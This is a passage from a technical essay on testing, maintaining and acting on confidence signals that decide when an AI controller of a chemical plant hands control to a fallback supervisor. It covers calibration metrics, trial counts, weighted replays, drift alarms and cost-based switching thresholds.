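| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 | No (0.53 against 0.76) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 | No (0.29 against 0.77) |

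All four models were overconfident late in their runs, when a low value would be most needed. Qwen2.5-32B was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth, but its pooled score of 0.125 does not show this. Fitting one correction curve to all the checkpoints cut that score to 0.028, which is almost perfect calibration, but left the late gaps practically unchanged. In the plant, a similar correction could make the signal look excellent over whole batches but leave it too high in the last two hours.

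Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its stated confidence was less well calibrated. That confidence still ranked Gemini's runs better than the step number did. In ALFWorld, the step number beat stated confidence on calibration, Brier score and AUROC for both models. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, well below chance, so it tended to be higher in runs that failed. Reversing the scores would give 0.71, still below the step number's 0.77.

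After correction, Llama's signal became a real example of signal A. The fitted curve was almost constant, and the resulting TC-ECE was below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498, about chance level. Ranking the available signals by calibration error would have put this one first.

A model's stated confidence in its individual actions and in the whole episode can also be wrong in opposite directions, so each needs its own test. In ALFWorld, agents stated too little confidence in their actions but, by the end of an episode, far too much confidence that it would succeed.

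The ALFWorld runs also show that a warning has to come early. In episodes with a clear error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. The agents' average confidence in the wrong action was about 0.85. In roughly six out of ten of these episodes the agent returned to where it had been, but no more than one in ten went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents had used to recover. A test should therefore record whether the signal fell and how long before the failure it did so.

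Adding the final length of the run to the HotpotQA baseline raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65, because long runs usually fail. Nobody knows the final length while a run is in progress, so comparing the agent with this baseline would have been unfair to the agent. The plant's batches all have the same length, but an operator's note written after a problem could leak the outcome in the same way if it got into the test data.

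Few runs reach the late steps, so calibration errors there are noisy, and the worst of several noisy errors will look bad. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same numbers of runs and found that its worst step typically had 2.2 times the pooled calibration error, and sometimes five times. The signed gap is more reliable when there are few runs.

The evidence on long runs comes only from fairly small open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs averaged 2.7 steps, and its late gap was calculated from 13 checkpoints. We don't know whether the strongest current models are also overconfident at step 40.

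### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the engineers test the system $N$ times and see no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a record would be $(1-p)^N$. The highest rate that would still produce it with probability $\delta$ is

$$p_{\max}=1-\delta^{1/N}$$

*CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way to certify control policies, applies this formula to whole episodes. Showing with 90% confidence that fewer than 5% of episodes fail requires about 45 episodes without a failure. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate networks, uses the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about $3/N$ after $N$ runs without a failure. Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore requires about 300 clean runs. With 3,000 independent trials and no failures, the bound is 0.1%. If one trial failed, the same bound would require about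 4,700 trials.

The plant makes 288 decisions a day, so it would reach 3,000 in under eleven days, but these would come from only 31 batches, and decisions in the same batch are not independent. If whole batches go well or badly together, the evidence amounts to 31 trials, and the bound on the share of bad batches is 9%. Even if the correlation between the outcomes of any two decisions in a batch is only 0.1, the 3,000 decisions contain roughly as much information as 286 independent ones. Getting 3,000 separate batches would take 1,000 days.

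A simulator can produce batches faster, but rerunning the same few orders doesn't solve the problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average success rate $\bar p$ from $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb E[\rho_i(1-\rho_i)]}{N}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of that chance across tasks. More runs per task shrink only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu use an example in which the agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of all tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Running each of 20 tasks 100 times leaves a standard error of 0.059, while running each of 200 tasks once gives 0.034 with a tenth as many runs. Repeated runs are still necessary for the within-task comparison.

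Engineers may also test the stages of a long task separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what this can prove when testers want to rule out an agent completing a dangerous task. The testers start the agent at each stage and see it fail every time. Suppose it fails ten times at each of four stages, and they want to claim with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of getting through all four within a given number of attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they can make that claim for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the stages it has already passed, they can make it for only 10.

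Both figures assume that a stage is no easier in use than in the test, whatever happened in earlier stages. A hidden common cause breaks this assumption. Suppose separate tests show that the model misreads a log entry 5% of the time and ignores the later temperature alarm 5% of the time. Both errors happen in 0.25% of cases if they are independent, but in 5% if the same misunderstanding causes both. The separate tests would give the same results either way because they do not measure whether the errors occur together, which is also why step confidences cannot be multiplied to get an episode probability.

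A switching program also needs evidence about each range of the signal, so each claim rests on fewer cases. In the plant's worked figures, 9 of 900 high-signal decisions ended badly. Even if all 900 were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.9%. The precision of an AUROC estimate is limited by the number of cases with the rarer outcome. If only 20 decisions went badly, the plant's records would show little about how well the signal separates good decisions from bad ones, even if they included thousands of good decisions.

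More labelled data also improves calibration much more than discrimination. Lin and colleagues fitted a correction curve and the step-number baseline to different numbers of labelled HotpotQA runs. With only 25 runs, both were better calibrated than the agent's raw confidence about three quarters of the time, and with 200 they almost always were. The baseline's AUROC stayed near 0.56 at every sample size, and the correction curve only recovered the ranking the raw confidence already had.

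### A minimum test report

A usable report on the plant's signal fits in one table. The results here are invented and extend the earlier example, in which 39 of every 1,000 decisions ended badly. The engineers used a simulator that they had checked against plant records, so they could leave the model in control when the signal was low.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Tank stays below 88 degrees for the next hour, with the model setting every target |
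| Conditions | Model version, prompt, feed suppliers and range of orders tested |
| Evidence | 60 orders with five runs each, making 300 batches and 28,800 decisions; 1,123 bad decisions, in 70 batches |
| Separation | None of these orders used to fit the signal or choose the threshold |
| Calibration error | 0.01, with ten groups of equal size |
| Signed gap by stage | −0.01 in hours one and two, +0.04 in hours seven and eight |
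| Brier score | 0.030, against 0.037 for a constant forecast |
| AUROC, pooled | 0.85, against 0.60 for elapsed time alone |
| AUROC, same order and same hour | 0.64 |
| Risk at the planned threshold | 1.0% at 90% coverage, against 3.9% at full coverage |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the 1.0%: 0.5% to 1.7%, from resampling whole orders |
| Warning time | Median of 25 minutes between the signal's fall and the tank reaching 88 degrees |

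Resampling means repeatedly drawing 60 orders at random from the 60 tested, with duplicates allowed, and recalculating the result each time. Drawing single decisions instead would treat the 480 decisions for one order as unrelated and give an interval that is far too narrow. If any part of the signal was fitted to the same data, the engineers should refit it for every draw. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA analysis, refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the fitted signals.

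The table gives reasons for caution about this signal, although an owner who saw only the calibration error and the pooled AUROC would probably approve it. Most of the pooled AUROC of 0.85 comes from telling difficult orders from easy ones, and the signal reads four points too high near the end of a batch. Twenty-five minutes is only slightly longer than the tank takes to settle at a new temperature, so a late handover may not prevent the overheating. The owner might reasonably use the signal to choose which orders the model starts, but ask for a better within-batch result before using it to trigger handovers in the last two hours. Either decision would apply only to the model version and feeds in the table, and would still require the conventional supervisor's results on the same orders.

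## Keeping the signal accurate in operation

The test results come from a plant where the model stayed in control whatever the signal read. If the plant's owner approves the signal and the switching program starts handing low-signal decisions to the fallback, the plant will run differently and its log will record different things. The fourth premise of the argument for switching is that the signal stays calibrated and keeps discriminating in use, but switching removes much of the evidence needed to check this.

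Samani and Atkeson list four problems that a system must account for to keep its reliability estimates accurate, and the plant has all four. As discussed earlier, outcomes are available only for the model output that the system uses or checks, and its estimates hold only for the model, machine and inputs that produced them. In addition, several models can make the same error, and an average can hide large but rare errors.

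### Decisions whose outcomes nobody sees

In five weeks the model makes about 10,000 decisions. At the rates in the earlier example, the signal is low on 1,000 of them. With the model in control throughout, 300 of those low-signal decisions and 90 of the other 9,000 would end badly, a failure rate of 3.9%. With switching on, the conventional supervisor runs the tank on the low-signal steps, so the model's logged failure rate falls to 90 in 9,000, or 1.0%, although the model has not improved. The logged rate would still be 1.0% if a new version would fail on 600 of the low-signal steps, or on none of them.

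Commands changed by a limiter also bias a refit of the confidence signal. Suppose the model requests 120 degrees, the limiter lowers the target to 85, and the tank peaks at 86. If engineers refit the signal to that outcome, they will count the model's request as a success, and the signal will then be too high in situations where the model requests 120. Engineers should therefore replay any decision where the limiter changed the target.

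To repair the record, the program must keep the model running during a handover. The model receives its usual prompt and returns targets, which the program stores but does not use. The program sends each case, with probability 0.05, to a simulator that engineers have validated against plant records. The simulator starts from the recorded state of the tank and lets the model set every target for the next hour, because the signal's probability is conditional on the model doing so. One simulated hour requires twelve model calls of twenty seconds each, so a replay takes at least four minutes.

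These results cannot simply join the log, which holds every high-signal decision but only one in twenty of the others. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the outcome of decision $i$ becomes known, and let $B_i$ be 1 if that outcome is bad. The estimated number of bad outcomes is

$$\hat B=\sum_{i\,\text{observed}}\frac{B_i}{\pi_i}$$

A decision left to the model has $\pi_i=1$ and counts once, while a replayed decision has $\pi_i=0.05$ and counts twenty times because it also represents nineteen others that nobody replayed.

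| Decisions | Number | Bad outcomes observed | Weight | Estimated bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | 9,000 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Handed over and replayed | 50 | 15 | 20 | 300 |
| Handed over, not replayed | 950 | Unknown | None | Counted in the row above |
| Total | 10,000 | | | 390 |

The estimate is back at 3.9%. Adding the replays without weights would give 105 failures in 9,050, or 1.2%. If a new version failed on 600 of the low-signal steps, about 30 of the 50 replays would fail, and the estimate would rise to 6.9%.

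Another sample of fifty replays could contain more or fewer than 15 failures, so the estimate of 300 failures has a standard error of about 75. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.4% to 5.4% for the overall failure rate, and the interval is wider if most replays come from a few batches. Any replay the simulator gets wrong also adds an error to the estimate that is multiplied by twenty.

The signal's own forecasts can reduce this noise. Suppose the signal predicts that a quarter of the handed-over decisions would fail, or 250 in total. That means 12.5 predicted failures among the 50 replays, but 15 occurred. The program multiplies the difference of 2.5 by 20 and adds the resulting 50 to the 250. The estimate is again 300, now with a standard error of about 64. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction of this type,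 called doubly robust because either accurate forecasts or accurate sampling probabilities are enough to remove the bias.

Qiao and colleagues studied systems that choose one of several actions and learn only from the outcome of the action they chose. A standard updating method produced ranges that contained the target 90% of outcomes in the log. But for an action the system might choose as rarely as once in a thousand times, the ranges would have contained only about 42% of outcomes. In a simulated task with two actions, weighting based on the sampling probabilities reduced the gap between target and actual performance from about 25 percentage points to 2. When the probabilities were wrong, weighting alone did not reduce the gap, while the doubly robust version kept it at 3 points.

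On records from an online shop and a stock portfolio, the standard method was already within about 2.5 points, and weighting made little difference. Weighting matters most when the choice of action depends strongly on the circumstances, and a program that switches based on confidence makes its choice depend on them by design. However, the guarantee covers only single choices, and an hour of model control involves twelve choices.

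Weighting cannot correct for decisions that had no chance of entering the record. If a program hands over every decision with confidence below 0.9 and replays none of them, it has no records in that range to weight. Replays that an engineer picked because they looked interesting cannot be weighted either, because nobody knows how likely each one was to be picked.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, apply the same idea to language model answers. Their program uses a quick score to accept an answer, reject it or send it for a more thorough check. It also sends a small random share of the clear cases for the thorough check and divides the resulting threshold adjustment by the probability of checking. They prove that the shares of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected stay close to chosen limits, whatever questions arrive and however poor the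 quick score is. With a poor score, though, the program must run more of the thorough checks.

### Changes in the plant, the model and the checker

Raw material from a new supplier might release more heat as it reacts, so a target that used to be safe would overheat the tank. The prompt would look much as it did before, but a curve fitted to the old material would give the wrong probability.

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, measured this effect on a small robot car. A neural network used the camera image to predict whether the car would still be on its track up to 50 frames later, with the existing controller driving. When the researchers darkened the scene, blurred the image, added noise to the steering and throttle, or delayed the processing, the network's average AUROC fell from 0.94 to between 0.68 and 0.77.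 Its calibration error averaged 0.274, and three standard correction curves fitted to normal driving reduced this only to between 0.218 and 0.233.

The network's own confidence was almost useless for recognising the altered conditions, with an AUROC of 0.54. A separate model did much better. It had learned to reproduce images from normal driving, so a badly reproduced image was probably unfamiliar, and this error detected the altered conditions with an AUROC of 0.83. Mao and colleagues used it to moderate the forecast $p$:

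$$\tilde p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{T}\right),\qquad T=T_k\,e^{w_\rho\rho+w_\delta\delta}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how unfamiliar the images are, and $\delta$ does the same for the car's movements and commands. $T_k$ is a constant for each horizon, and the weights $w_\rho$ and $w_\delta$ come from artificially altered data. A forecast of 0.95 stays at 0.95 when $T=1$ and drops to 0.73 when $T=3$. The average calibration error fell to 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best alternative.

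The method still leaves errors large enough to matter at a threshold of 0.9, including an average error of 0.121 in normal driving. It also concerns a small image network, and a language model might behave differently. An earlier framework, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), deals with another problem in such forecasts, which is that over long horizons the predicted images given to the safety check can drift far from the images it was trained on.

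The robot car also shows how a controller can create its own unfamiliar conditions. When noise was added to the steering, the images looked normal at first, but the car then left its usual line and the camera recorded views missing from the training data. The image score detected the steering faults nearly as well as the visual ones, and adding $\delta$ did not measurably improve calibration. In the plant, a sticking valve might similarly lead to an unusual combination of temperature and feed rate.

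Even improving the signal changes which states the model encounters. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) describes this problem for a robot with a learned obstacle detector. Calibrating the detector on the places the robot visits changes the robot's routes, so the calibration guarantee no longer applies. The remedy is to measure the worst error over all positions in an environment, whichever route the robot takes. The plant's engineers could similarly start simulator tests from the whole permitted range of temperatures and feed rates.

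A supplier can replace a model without changing its name, and an engineer can edit one sentence of the prompt. Samani and Atkeson recommend recording each change and estimating reliability again afterwards. They mention language model agents that controlled a 3D printer and received new documentation when they moved to a new printer. Because the printer and the documentation changed together, it is hard to say which change affected the results. The plant could detect an unannounced model update by sending the model the same fifty stored prompts every night and comparing the targets it returns with earlier ones.

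Updates can also make a checker less independent. Suppose a model and a second model that checks its targets agree on 92% of decisions, then on 98% after their common supplier updates both. The first model may have improved, or the two may now make the same mistakes. Samani and Atkeson cite a study of molecule design in which every language model underestimated the same quantity, so reweighting their predictions could not remove the error. Only comparison with a source other than the models, such as a second thermometer or a laboratory measurement, can show which explanation is right.

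*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a model calibrated while answering alone can lose its statistical guarantee when its prompt includes other models' answers. A monitor for unusual questions does not detect this, because the question stays the same. In the plant, the guarantee could be lost if an engineer added the checker's comments to the controller's prompt.

Rare, large errors need separate attention because an average can hide them. Suppose that once in 500 decisions the model misreads a Fahrenheit figure in the log as Celsius and asks for 176 degrees instead of 80. If its other targets are half a degree off, its average error rises only from 0.5 to 0.7 degrees. Samani and Atkeson point out that a standard Kalman filter gives such an error the same weight as an ordinary one, and they recommend robust filters that discount it. A random 5% sample of decisions will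 also miss most of these errors. The engineers should examine every command beyond a fixed limit and report how often such commands occur, separately from the average error.

### Updating the signal while the plant runs

The simplest update is to refit the curve that converts raw scores to probabilities, perhaps once a month. The refit must include the weighted replays, or it will have no data below the switching threshold. As in the tests before use, refitting can correct the probabilities but cannot help if the raw scores no longer rank correct decisions above incorrect ones.

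Between refits, the program can give old outcomes less weight. If each batch counts 0.95 times as much as the one after it, half of the total weight falls on the last 14 batches, or four and a half days. This weighting makes the effective sample smaller. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for agents that call other software, calculates the effective number of cases as $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and treats a threshold based on few effective cases as fragile. A factor of 0.95 gives 39 effective batches. If 23% of batches contain a bad decision, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so a rise to 30% could be chance. A factor of 0.99 reduces the standard error to 3 points but takes 23 days to shift half of the weight to new batches.

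Samani and Atkeson mention ParetoBandit, a program that gives older results less weight when it chooses which language model should answer a query. Its developers tested it on stored results with artificial shifts, so its performance in live use is unknown.

A third method adjusts a margin of error directly. Suppose a program forecasts the tank's peak temperature over the next hour and puts a range around the forecast. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from past errors. If 90% of them were below two degrees, the range extends two degrees either side of the forecast and has about a 90% chance of containing the next peak. This holds only if the next case is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every order of the cases was equally likely, and a new feed breaks that assumption.

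Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$ that changes after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

The range at step $t$ is wide enough to have contained a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the past outcomes. If the new peak falls outside the range, $\text{err}_t$ is 1, otherwise it is 0, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by $0.9\gamma$ and widens the next range, while a hit raises it by $0.1\gamma$ and narrows the range slightly. The two balance when one forecast in ten misses. Gibbs and Candès prove that for any sequence of outcomes

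$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With their step size of 0.005 and $\alpha_1=0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$, so after 1,000 forecasts the miss rate could still be 18 points from its target. The bound falls to one point after about 18,100 forecasts, or 63 days in the plant. With a step ten times larger, it would fall to one point in a week, but the width would fluctuate.

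This guarantee applies to the long-run average, and the chance of a miss on the next decision can be much higher. Starting from $\alpha_t=0.1$, it takes 23 misses in a row to push $\alpha_t$ below zero, at which point the range includes every temperature and cannot miss. Each outcome also arrives an hour late, so the plant could see nearly three hours of wrong ranges first. The average also covers all forecasts, but the switching program leaves the model in control only when the whole range is below 88 degrees, and the misses may be concentrated in those steps. A later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods, but using them to show that the miss rate stays near the target requires assumptions about how smoothly the data behave.

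Missing outcomes make the steps more erratic. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) gives a version of the rule that divides each step by the probability of observing the outcome. With a 5% replay rate and a step size of 0.005, one miss would lower $\alpha_t$ by 0.09, for example from 0.1 to 0.01. A plant that relies on replays therefore needs a much smaller step size, which slows adjustment.

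In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a language model with access to documents answered questions with ten options, and a program returned a set of options meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. After a harmful change in the mix of questions, sets based on a fixed threshold missed the right option 48.6% of the time. Adaptive sets missed it only 10.7% of the time, but they contained 8.9 of the ten options on average, so they told the user very little. Their miss rate barely moved, so monitoring it would not have revealed the change. In the plant, this would be like a temperature range so wide that it always includes 88 degrees. The switching program would hand over every decision even though the miss rate looked perfect.

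### Alarms for lost calibration

An engineer could test every day whether recent outcomes still match the signal and raise an alarm when the result is significant at the 5% level. If the signal stayed accurate, this would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, avoids this with a statistical bet. For each forecast, the program records where the outcome fell in the predicted distribution, then ranks this value among all the earlier ones. If calibration has not changed, every rank is equally likely. The program bets at fair odds that some ranks will turn up more often, using the pattern so far, and $e_t$ is the payoff per unit staked. It tracks

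$$M_t=e_t\,(M_{t-1}+w_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{t(t+1)},\qquad M_0=0$$

and raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches 20. The small new stake $w_t$ at every step lets the program detect a change that begins at any time. If nothing changes, fair bets rarely multiply the money by 20, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

The alarm responds to change, so a signal that has always read ten points too high will not set it off. On 10,000 simulated data streams, Farran found that the alarm detected changes about as often as the best standard detectors, but much more slowly when a change affected only some of the inputs. A new feed that the plant uses for one product would be such a change. Detection also tends to be slower after a long stable period. The evidence of a change fades as new outcomes become part of the comparison, so the alarm may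 never detect a change it misses at first.

*Who Drifted* (2026) tested alarms of this kind where one language model judges another's output and either model could change. A conventional test on a moving window raised false alarms in 67% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 75% on another. The betting method raised them in 3% and detected between 83% and 100% of the changes in the judge.

Real data can violate the assumptions behind these guarantees. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a set of related detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs on real forecast streams, at every threshold tested. Routinely updating the forecasts helped, but the automatic response to the alarms did harm. The plant will probably have the same problem because decisions within a batch are not independent. Its engineers could feed the alarm one value per batch and run it on old records from a stable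 period to count how often it goes off. Even then, an alarm should probably trigger an investigation rather than an automatic refit.

Checking repeatedly also causes false alarms within a batch. If the program had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 96 independent decisions, 62% of good batches would trigger at least one. *E-valuator* (2025) found that recalibrating the scores of a program that checks agents does not solve this, but a sequential test kept false alarms within the chosen rate on every dataset. For learned robot controllers, *SAFE* (2025) sets a threshold that varies over the run, so that a successful run has a chosen probability of staying below it throughout. This guarantee again requires new runs to resemble those used to set the threshold.

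### When the signal itself is in doubt

The switching program needs a third state, besides high and low, for when there is no valid reading. It should enter this state if the engineers have not tested the current model version or prompt, if a measurement lies outside the tested range, if too few effective cases remain, if the replays have stopped, or if an alarm is unresolved. Ordinary software faults tend to leave an old reading in place instead. For example, if the script that computes the signal crashes and the last value of 0.97 stays in memory, the program will leave the model in control for as long as the fault lasts.

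According to *ToolChain-CRC*, no method can certify the same level of risk after conditions drift without an assumption that connects the old conditions to the new ones. Mao and colleagues move doubtful values towards 0.5, but this only partly solves the problem. A value of 0.5 triggers a handover at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.4, and the true chance of success may be lower than 0.5.

A missing reading, unlike a low one, is not evidence that the model is likely to fail, so the program should respond with whatever the designers chose for running without a signal. Under the losses assumed for the plant, the conventional supervisor loses 7.8 units per step if it runs all the time, and the model loses 3.9. If a network fault has cut off the signal but the model and feed have not changed, leaving the model in control loses less. After a silent model update, nobody knows the new failure rate.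 The model would be the better choice only if that rate were below 7.8%, so the supervisor should take over until there is evidence that it is.

The model can keep proposing targets in the meantime. One simulator could replay a day's 288 proposals in about 19 hours, so the engineers could repeat the original tests on the new version without letting it control the tank.

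## The rule for handing control to a fallback

The last premise of the argument for switching is that when the signal is low, the fallback does better than the model and takes over in time. Even if the other premises hold, so that the plant's signal is an accurate probability and stays accurate, the switching program still needs a threshold below which it hands over control. The threshold of 0.9 in the earlier examples was arbitrary.

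### Comparing the two costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the model fails if it stays in control, and $C$ the cost of a failure. Keeping the model then costs $pC$ on average. The fallback fails with probability $f$, loses $L$ in performance because its targets are conservative, and costs $S$ to switch to, so handing over costs $fC+L+S$. Handing over is cheaper when

$$p>f+\frac{L+S}{C}$$

With $f=0.01$, $L=2$, $S=1$ and $C=100$, the threshold is 0.04. The program should hand over when the probability of success falls below 0.96.

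The idea comes from Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which studied pattern recognition programs that may decline to classify an input. In his model, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes it, a wrong answer has one penalty and declining has another, and the best strategy is to decline whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher. A controller can't decline, because something has to set the tank's targets, so the expected penalty for using the fallback replaces Chow's fixed penalty for declining.

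The value of $f$ should be the fallback's failure rate in the situation where it would take over. On the low-signal steps of the plant's first worked example, the supervisor's 10% failure rate and cost of 5 units give a threshold of 0.15. The model's failure rate of 30% is well above that, so the supervisor should take over. If the supervisor fails on those steps as often as the model, the threshold rises to 0.35 and the model should keep control.

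The table applies the threshold of 0.04 to the three signals compared earlier, for a model that succeeds 90% of the time. Signal A is always 0.90, signal B is either 0.99 or 0.81, and signal C is the badly scaled copy of B.

| Signal | What the program does | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the model | 10 |
| A | Hands over every decision | 4 |
| B | Hands over the half that reads 0.81 | 2.5 |
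| C, uncorrected | Hands over every decision | 4 |
| Always 0.97 | Keeps the model | 10 |

Signal B saves 7.5 units per decision. Signal A can save 6 of those even though it doesn't distinguish between decisions, because that only requires knowing that the fallback is better on average. The other 1.5 units come from signal B's ability to distinguish between decisions.

The last row shows the loss from overconfidence. A reading of 0.97 implies a failure probability of 0.03, just under the threshold, so the program keeps the model. The true failure probability is 0.10, so each decision loses 6 units more on average than handing over would. Underconfidence does much less harm. If the signal reads 0.90 when the truth is 0.97, the program loses 4 units by handing over instead of an average of 3 by keeping the model. An unnecessary handover wastes at most 4 units here, while a missed one can waste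 up to 96, so designers who are unsure about the signal should lean towards handing over. An error that doesn't cross the threshold adds no loss, so a signal can be far off at 0.5 without doing any harm.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. The plant's invented test report gives a reason to use separate thresholds too. The signal read four points too high in the last two hours of a batch. The threshold is only four points below certain success, so even a reading of 1.00 would justify a handover during those hours. The program needs either a corrected signal or a separate threshold for that period.

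### When one decision follows another

The rule so far treats each decision as if it stood alone. Once the fallback is in control, the program faces a different comparison. Staying costs $fC+L$, and returning to the model costs $pC+S$, so returning pays when

$$p<f+\frac{L-S}{C}$$

With the same numbers, this threshold is 0.02. The program should switch to the fallback when the model's failure probability rises above 0.04 and switch back only when it falls below 0.02. Between these values, whichever is in control stays in control. A thermostat has a similar gap to keep a heater from switching on and off every few seconds.

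Suppose the true failure probability is steady at 0.04, but noise makes the readings alternate between 0.035 and 0.045. With a single threshold at 0.04, control changes at every step. If the loss is 4 for each model step, 3 for each fallback step and 1 for each change, the average loss is 4.5 per step, which is worse than using either the model or the fallback throughout. With two thresholds, the program hands over control once, and the loss is then 3 per step.

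The gap comes from counting all of $S$ in a single step. If the program keeps the same choice for an hour, it can spread $S$ over twelve steps, and the thresholds become about 0.031 and 0.029. But it then can't respond to new information during that hour.

Several weak readings can also justify a handover that no single one would. Say there is a 1% chance that the model has misread the log, which would raise its failure probability from 0.01 to 0.30. A low reading is three times as likely after a misreading. Each low reading then triples the odds:

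| Low readings in a row | Probability of a misreading | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.013 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.019 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.034 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.072 |

The third reading, ten minutes after the first, crosses the threshold. This calculation treats the readings as independent evidence. If one oddly worded log entry stays in the prompt and lowers all three readings, the second and third add almost no evidence, and the probability of a misreading stays near 3%.

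Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if the fallback can still help afterwards. Samani and Atkeson recommend estimating the chance that a command already in use will still succeed, given its progress so far, and then continuing, switching or stopping, whichever has the highest expected value. They also recommend accounting for both the delay and the cost of handing a decision to a person.

In the plant, suppose there is a 10% chance that the tank has started to overheat, and the next reading, in five minutes, will settle it. If the tank is fine, the model fails with probability 0.01. If it is overheating, the model fails half the time. The overall failure probability is 0.059, so the simple rule calls for a handover, at a cost of 4. The alternative is to wait for the reading and hand over only if it is bad:

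| Fallback | Cost of handing over a hot tank | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 4 | 1.3 | Wait |
| Conventional supervisor, too slow to save 30% of hot tanks | 33 | 4.2 | Hand over now |

The simple rule switches to a fast fallback too early, since the program loses nothing by waiting. With a slow fallback, the program has to switch while the evidence is still weak. If it waits until the tank is nearly at 88 degrees, $f$ will have risen so far that the rule may leave the model in control, even though an earlier handover would have prevented the problem.

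### Checking before deciding

The program can also pay for more evidence immediately, for instance by asking a second model to check the targets. Suppose a check costs 0.5 units, catches 80% of bad commands and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and the program hands over whatever the check flags. The average cost is then

$$0.5+4\,(0.05+0.75p)+100\,(0.2p)=0.7+23p$$

The terms are the losses from the check itself, the handovers and the failures the check misses. Checking has a lower expected loss than both keeping the model ($100p$) and handing over (4) when $p$ is between about 0.009 and 0.143. Outside that range the program should skip the check, keeping the model when $p$ is lower and handing over when $p$ is higher. With signal A, checking every decision would reduce the average loss from 4 to 3.

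A check is worth running only if its result could change what the program does. If $p$ is 0.19, a command that passes this check still has a 4.7% chance of failing, which is above the threshold, so the program would hand over control whatever the result.

Weaker checks are useless over a much wider range of failure probabilities. If 10% of commands fail, 8.7% of those that pass a check as weak as GPT-4's on the toy-block plans would still fail.

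### Fixing the share of handovers

Few systems so far set their threshold from costs. Many instead fix the share of decisions to hand over according to budget, which makes sense when the fallback is a larger, more expensive model.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, April 2026) paired a small model with a large one in text-based simulations. The small model reasons about the situation, then names an action in a separate call. If the action's tokens are too improbable on average, the large model reasons afresh and its action takes effect without further checks. The authors ran the small model alone on 100 episodes, then chose the threshold at which the large model would have been called about five times per episode.

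To test the signal, they also had GPT-5.2 judge 2,411 steps, and it labelled 856 wrong. The token probabilities of the action separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.7. The probabilities of the reasoning text did worse, at 0.60 to 0.68.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, October 2026) describes StepGate, which does something similar for a very small model that calls software tools. A regression estimates the probability that a proposed call is wrong, using inputs that include token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, the format of the call and earlier errors in the episode. Two thresholds mark off the same three regions as in the checking example. A call that is unlikely to be wrong runs, one in the middle gets a further local check and perhaps one revision, and one that is likely to be wrong goes to the stronger model. Younesi chose the thresholds so that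 about 30% of actions would go to the stronger model.

Both studies included a baseline that hands over the same share of steps at random. The StepGate figures are for 100 tasks averaging about four steps each.

| Success rate | First model alone | Random handover | Handover by signal | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDAct, household tasks | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| ReDAct, grid navigation | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
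| StepGate, office software | 48% | 60% | 69% | 82% |

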